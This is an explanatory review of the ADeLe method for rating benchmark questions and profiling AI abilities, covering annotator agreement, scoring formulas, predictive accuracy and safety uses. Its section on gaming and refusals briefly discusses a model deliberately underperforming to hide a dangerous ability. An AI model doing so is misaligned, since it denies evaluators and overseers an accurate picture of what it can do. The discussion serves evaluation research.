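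Similar results from different language models are weaker evidence that the levels are right, because the models learn from much of the same text and may share ideas about what is difficult, including ideas that fit people better than machines. Fairly poor ratings can also predict success. Llama's ratings did so reasonably well, even though its agreement with humans on knowledge of the formal sciences was just 0.54, well below the usual threshold. DeepSeek-V3 also fell below the threshold on that scale, with 0.67. The comparison does not include recalculated ability profiles or validity percentages, so it's unclear how much those would change with another annotator.

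The study of disagreements also addresses the overlap by checking, for each scale, whether GPT-4o tended to fail the questions on which its ratings departed from the human consensus. The average correlation was −0.06, and the team concludes that there is little or no association. But positive and negative correlations largely cancel out in that average. They range from −0.35 for attention to 0.38 for knowledge of the applied sciences, and five of the 18 are larger than 0.28 in absolute value. With 50 questions per scale, chance alone would produce about one that large. The signs don't form a clear pattern, so these results don't prove self-rating, but they are less reassuring than the average suggests.

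Among individual questions, the team reports finding none that GPT-4o rated two or more levels below the consensus, but gives several examples that it rated much higher. On the scale for knowledge of the applied sciences, the humans gave a question about the results of fertilisation a 0 and GPT-4o gave it a 4, perhaps because they disagreed about whether biology belongs on that scale. GPT-4o answered the question correctly. On the scale for calibrating knowns and unknowns, the humans gave a physics question about a ball rolling inside a cone a 2 and GPT-4o gave it a 4, but GPT-4o answered it incorrectly.

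The supplement mistakenly says that GPT-4o rated the questions in these examples as easier than the humans did, and so treats its correct answers as support for its ratings. GPT-4o had rated them as harder, so its wrong answers are the ones that fit the ratings. Those wrong answers are also what one would expect if GPT-4o sometimes rated how hard a question was for itself, though a handful of examples can't show how often that happens.

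The team also used GPT-4o to screen the battery's questions, so changing the annotator doesn't remove its influence on which ones are included. A researcher reviewed 50 of the questions that GPT-4o had marked as having a wrong answer, and agreed on 32%, disagreed on 6% and was unsure about 62%. The filter probably removed many bad questions, but it may also have raised GPT-4o's score, because GPT-4o would presumably have answered many of the removed questions differently from the answer key.

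### Rating a new benchmark

Someone applying the rubrics to a new benchmark should first have people rate a sample of its questions, because good agreement between the model and people on ADeLe's battery may not carry over to legal or medical cases, for example. The sample should include enough questions at the highest levels, and the annotators should know the subject well enough to judge them. An average rWG alone is less useful than a report of how often the model's ratings exactly match people's and whether they tend to be too high or too low.

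The annotator should preferably not be one of the models under test. Anyone who uses a model other than GPT-4o should also have it rate a few hundred questions from the original battery, because a newer model may apply the rubrics better but still be systematically stricter or more generous. Its level 4 would then not be comparable with the level 4 used to calculate existing ability scores. A second annotator can then show whether the main conclusions hold when the annotating model changes.

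If human results exist for the benchmark, it is worth checking whether people do worse on questions with higher ratings, taking each scale separately and comparing questions that make similar demands on the other scales. To judge what the benchmark measures, the evaluator should decide which scales match what its makers claim it measures before looking at the ratings, and publish that decision with the number of questions at each level.

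## How far the ability profiles support prediction and safety forecasts

Once every question has its demand levels, evaluators can use a model's right and wrong answers to calculate its ability scores or to train an assessor that predicts its future results. The assessor learns directly from the demand levels and does not use the ability scores, so its accurate predictions are evidence for the demand levels but not necessarily for the scores.

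### How an ability score is computed

An ability is best measured with questions that demand nothing else, but such questions are rare. Zhou and colleagues therefore count a question toward a scale only if it has no higher rating on any other scale. Their supplement gives three examples, all rated 2 for identifying relevant information. They count a question about population, which has no rating above 2. They exclude a question about a Baron Todd, rated 3 for attention, and one about a 58-year-old man, rated 5 for knowledge of the applied sciences, because a model might fail them for lack of those other abilities.

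The next step is to work out the share of the remaining questions that the model got right at each level from 1 to 5, and to fit a logistic curve to the five results:

P(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(x − b)))

Here x is the demand level, b is the level at which the model succeeds half the time, and k is how steeply its success rate falls. Levels with fewer than 100 questions count for less in the fit. The team also add an artificial data point at level 20, where they assume every model fails, and give it half the total weight. This assumption can affect the scores of strong models, because the battery has no questions hard enough to show where their success rates fall.

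The ability score is the area under the curve from level 0 upward, or ln(1 + e^(kb)) / k. For a steep curve, the score is almost the same as b. If b is 4, the score is 4.02 when k is 1 and 4.25 when k is 0.5. Using the area prevents negative scores, which would make no sense on a scale that starts at zero.

### When a failure counts against the wrong ability

The policy analysts who plotted the profiles of 21 models object that this procedure can attribute a failure to the wrong ability. They imagine a question rated level 4 for formal sciences and level 3 for natural sciences, and a model that scores 6 and 1 on those scales. The model will probably fail because its natural sciences ability is too low. But the question has a higher rating for formal sciences, so the failure lowers the model's formal sciences score and doesn't count toward its natural sciences score.

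The analysts also point out that one ability can make up for another. For example, a model might be asked for the distance between two villages and given documents from which to calculate it. The task seems to require attention and mathematics, but a model that can recall the distance from training needs neither.

Their third example compares two questions, one rated 5 for reasoning and at most 2 on every other scale, and one rated 5 on every scale. The second is surely harder, but both count equally toward the reasoning score. This problem is worst at level 5, because ratings stop there and the procedure excludes no questions. The scores of the strongest models therefore depend heavily on questions that may be hard for several reasons.

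Zhou and colleagues chose this shortcut because covering every combination of levels would, by their count, take 6^19 questions, or about 600 trillion. They accept that the scores depend on which demands tend to occur together in the battery, and that this may make the scores less accurate. The analysts expect a better procedure to leave their overall trends much the same. That is plausible for averages over many models, but less reassuring for someone who wants to know why a particular model fails.

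The supplement includes a test of how much the scores can predict by themselves. For each scale, a formula converts the gap between the model's ability a and the question's demand d into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(d − a)). The 18 probabilities are then averaged together with the chance of guessing correctly. In the analysts' example, two gaps give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Their ordinary average is 0.50, but their geometric mean, which gives more weight to the lower probability, is 0.32.

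The best version of the formula uses an average between these two kinds and reaches an AUROC of 0.757, compared with about 0.84 for the trained assessors. GPT-4o's single rating of general difficulty reached 0.729 on familiar tasks, though with the help of training on each model's results. The 18 scores carry information about success, but comparing a profile with a task's demands is likely to give much weaker predictions than the published assessors make.

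A more direct check would be to invent test-takers with known abilities, simulate their answers and see whether the procedure recovers those abilities. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of check on a related method in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*. Three of the five authors also worked on ADeLe. Running the same check on ADeLe's procedure would show how often it attributes a failure to the wrong ability.

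### How well the assessors predict

The table gives the AUROC and calibration error of several assessors. To calculate calibration error, researchers group predictions by their stated probability, compare each group's average prediction with its actual success rate, and average the gaps. An error of 0.022 means the probabilities were off by about two percentage points on average. All figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the stronger ones.

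| What the assessor uses | New questions, familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ADeLe ratings and guessability | 0.839 / 0.011 | 0.810 / 0.022 | 0.747 / 0.037 |
| The question's text, read by a fine-tuned Llama model | 0.840 / 0.043 | 0.788 / 0.075 | 0.692 / 0.121 |
| Only volume, atypicality and guessability | 0.742 / 0.006 | 0.701 / 0.045 | 0.644 / 0.089 |
| Everything except those three | 0.827 / 0.010 | 0.798 / 0.022 | 0.731 / 0.042 |

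The strongest alternative to ADeLe is the fine-tuned Llama, a language model with 8 billion parameters that the team trained to predict success from the wording of a question. It ranks questions from familiar tasks as well as ADeLe does, and questions from new tasks only slightly worse. One of ADeLe's secondary authors concedes that the gain in AUROC is small and suspects that the battery has too few hard questions to show a larger one. ADeLe's advantages in calibration and computation are clearer. According to Zhou and colleagues, training an assessor for one model took 4 seconds on a laptop processor with ADeLe's ratings and 300 hours on a graphics processor with Llama.

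An assessor can be well calibrated and still not help predict which questions a model will fail. On familiar tasks, for example, an assessor that gave every question the model's average success rate would be well calibrated.

The decline also differs between kinds of model, which the averages don't show. For GPT-4o, the AUROC falls only from 0.882 on familiar tasks to 0.852 on new tasks and 0.826 on new benchmarks. For o1, which reasons at length before answering, it falls from 0.853 to 0.811 and then to 0.710. Leading models now generally reason this way, so o1's results are probably the better guide to how well the method would work today. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to gaps in the battery's coverage. They expect more varied questions to restore the accuracy seen on familiar tasks, but they have not yet tested this.

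Microsoft states that the method predicts performance on new tasks with "~88% accuracy" and names GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B as examples. This figure is almost certainly an AUROC, since the two models' AUROCs were 0.882 and 0.870. Those AUROCs are for new questions from familiar tasks, and on new tasks they were 0.852 and 0.843.

The difference matters because accuracy, the share of predictions that are right, can be high even when AUROC is low. The o1 model answered 84% of the battery correctly, so always predicting success would give 84% accuracy but an AUROC of only 0.5.

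### How much comes from length, novelty and guessing

Three of the assessor's inputs (volume, atypicality and guessability) don't describe abilities in the usual sense. An assessor using only these three achieves about 70% of the full assessor's improvement over guessing on familiar tasks, and nearly 60% on new benchmarks.

The other 16 scales predict almost as well without the three inputs, with the AUROC falling by only 0.012 to 0.016. The two sets of inputs must therefore contain much of the same information, perhaps because questions that demand more reasoning also tend to take longer. This overlap means the ablations (tests that remove some inputs) can't show how much of a model's failure comes from weak reasoning and how much from length.

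Zhou and colleagues take the success of the three inputs as evidence that length, familiarity and answer format influence benchmark scores that are supposed to reflect something else. That criticism seems right, but the same problem limits what ADeLe can explain, because its questions come from those benchmarks.

Some failures would remain unpredictable even with perfect ratings. A model may have memorised an answer, may respond differently when asked the same question twice, or may fail on one wording of a question but not another. The two wordings would usually get the same ratings, so the assessor could not predict the difference.

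### Trends over time, and comparisons with METR and Epoch

The policy analysts combined the 18 scales into ten groups. For each group, they fitted a straight line through the models that scored at least as high as every earlier one. The lines fitted well for every group except attention, and the analysts saw no sign of a plateau. The best model and the trend line had both passed level 5 in every group. On the volume scale, level 5 corresponds to at least 16 hours of work for a competent person.

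On most of the volume scale, each level represents roughly ten times as much working time as the level below, so a straight line on that scale implies exponential growth in the length of tasks that models can do. This agrees with the time horizon, the best-known measure of AI progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, calculates the time horizon by timing skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and finding the task length at which a model succeeds half the time.

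The ADeLe team point out that their preprint appeared a few weeks before METR's paper and already showed that volume predicts success. They argue that one dimension explains too little and that the other scales substantially improve prediction, and the ablations support this. But METR measured how long people took, while ADeLe uses GPT-4o's estimate. Only 48 questions in the battery have a volume of 5, so the agreement between the two trends is more informative than any conversion of ADeLe scores into hours.

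The team objects to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, because it uses item response theory. The index's scale can shift when Epoch adds models or benchmarks, and it doesn't show what a model is good at. ADeLe avoids both problems, but it doesn't give a single figure for overall progress.

The 2025 survey writer who favoured ADeLe built a combined figure anyway, weighting each ability by its usefulness for prediction, though Zhou cautioned that the abilities can't strictly be combined. The figure showed very rapid growth that slowed to what might be a linear trend, whereas the analysts found steady growth throughout. A forecast based on ADeLe can thus depend on how the forecaster combines the scales.

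### What the current version cannot measure

The trends are least certain for the strongest models. The battery contains only 19 level-5 questions for attention and 23 for identifying relevant information, compared with 1,390 for knowledge of the applied sciences. Any score above 5 is extrapolated from questions at level 5 or below. Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric that would divide the questions now rated 5+ into levels from 5 to 10+, so that existing ratings would stay valid.

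All of ADeLe's questions are text, and the models answer without tools. The scores therefore don't cover most of what AI agents do, such as operating a computer or revising a plan after an error. Adding questions will not be enough to extend ADeLe to agents. *Agent psychometrics* (2026), a study of programming agents, found that the state of the code and the tests a solution must pass help predict a task's difficulty better than the problem statement alone. ADeLe's rater is given only the written task, so it would not have this information.

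The analysts' 21 models also exclude Anthropic's Claude models. Adding models can only raise the frontier, so the analysts think they have probably underestimated it. They suspect the effect on their overall results is fairly small, because they already include a good share of the leading models.

In May 2026 the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence still offered version 1.0 of ADeLe on its project page and invited outsiders to add benchmarks, levels and scales. The ADeLe team acknowledge that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since they designed it. Microsoft mentions results for GPT-5, which came out in 2025, but no one seems to have published ADeLe profiles of the leading models of late 2026.

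Prunty and colleagues have come closest to producing a successor. They wrote rubrics for 18 capabilities, including working memory, which ADeLe lacks, and profiled six AI systems. They also asked 410 employees which capabilities matter in their work. The resulting suitability scores measure how well a system's strengths match a job's priorities, not whether the system is good enough to do the job. Prunty and colleagues recommend using the scores only to choose what to pilot.

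### Gaming and refusals

Developers can raise a model's ADeLe scores without aiming at ADeLe. Its questions come from public benchmarks, so a model trained to do well on those benchmarks will look more able on ADeLe too. The survey writer thought that obscurity had so far protected ADeLe from gaming, and one of the secondary authors considers it impossible to train a model directly against it, but neither point rules out this indirect effect. The atypicality scale is only a partial safeguard, because GPT-4o can't check what another model saw in training.

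Scores may also be too low if models refuse to answer some questions. The survey writer, who used ADeLe to examine whether models were becoming more uneven, posted several AI-written reviews of the survey in the comments. According to one review, a refusal might register as lost ability when only the model's policy had changed. The writer found many errors in the reviews and gave them 4 out of 10 overall, but this point is sound. Few of ADeLe's exam questions seem likely to provoke refusals, though some on chemistry or medicine might. Evaluators could check for this by counting refusals separately.

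Deliberate underperformance is a greater concern for safety. The survey discusses it as a threat to evaluations in general. A model that hid a dangerous ability would get a low score and a reassuring forecast, and ADeLe's calculation would not distinguish this from real inability.

### Uses in AI safety

One of ADeLe's secondary authors has made the fullest argument for using it in AI safety. Developers could set thresholds for particular abilities, such as planning or the self-knowledge that deception might require, and take more precautions when a model approaches them. Profiles could also show whether a test of hacking skill measures knowledge of computer security or the ability to carry out an attack. And assessors could flag situations in which a model is likely to behave unsafely, so that operators could avoid using it there.

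The second of these uses is closest to what ADeLe already does with benchmarks. The others need scales it doesn't yet have, such as planning and self-control. Thresholds would also need evidence that harm becomes more likely at a certain level, and so far the team have predicted only whether models answer questions correctly. Steady growth on the existing scales is useful background for early warning, but it can't show when a model will be able to carry out a long, harmful task on its own.

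An ability profile also doesn't show what a model tends to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, extend the approach to such propensities. Several of them also worked on ADeLe. More ability is always an advantage, but a model can have too much or too little of a propensity. They therefore give each question a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and model the chance of success as

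P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the model's propensity, σ is the logistic function, a sets how sharply success falls outside the limits, and the factor A scales the curve so that it peaks at 1. Suppose a model biased towards red must pick the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight bias leads to failure. If the blue pot holds $200, the model can have a much stronger bias and still choose correctly.

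Romero-Alvarado and colleagues instructed 12 models to show different degrees of four tendencies: preference for red or blue, attitude to risk, introversion, and answering beyond their knowledge. The measured propensities usually followed the instructions closely. They then added propensity ratings to ADeLe's demand ratings on six of its benchmarks. This raised the assessor's AUROC by an average of 0.019 on benchmarks absent from its training data, with gains for 10 of 12 models, but the gain was negligible on benchmarks it had been trained on.

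This is a promising sign that abilities and propensities can share one framework, but the improvement is small and the propensities studied are far from the ones that worry safety researchers most. The study did not cover deception. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more for agents and long tasks, which they left to future work.

### What to check in a profile or forecast

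The first things to check behind an ability score are the fitted curve and the number of questions at each point. Small differences between scores above 5 mean little. If a profile is uneven, reading some of the failed questions can help show whether another demand explains the failures.

Readers of a forecast should check whether it came from the ability scores or from a trained assessor, and whether the test used new questions, new tasks or new benchmarks. Testing on new benchmarks is usually closest to real use. A report should give the AUROC, the calibration error and the result of always predicting the model's average. Anyone planning to rely on an assessor should also try it on a few hundred of their own tasks, with the model version, instructions and tools they intend to use.

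Safety decisions need more evidence than an ability profile, and a low ADeLe score should not by itself justify removing a safeguard. Evaluators should report refusals separately, look for signs that the model performed below its ability, and test it as an agent if people will use it as one.
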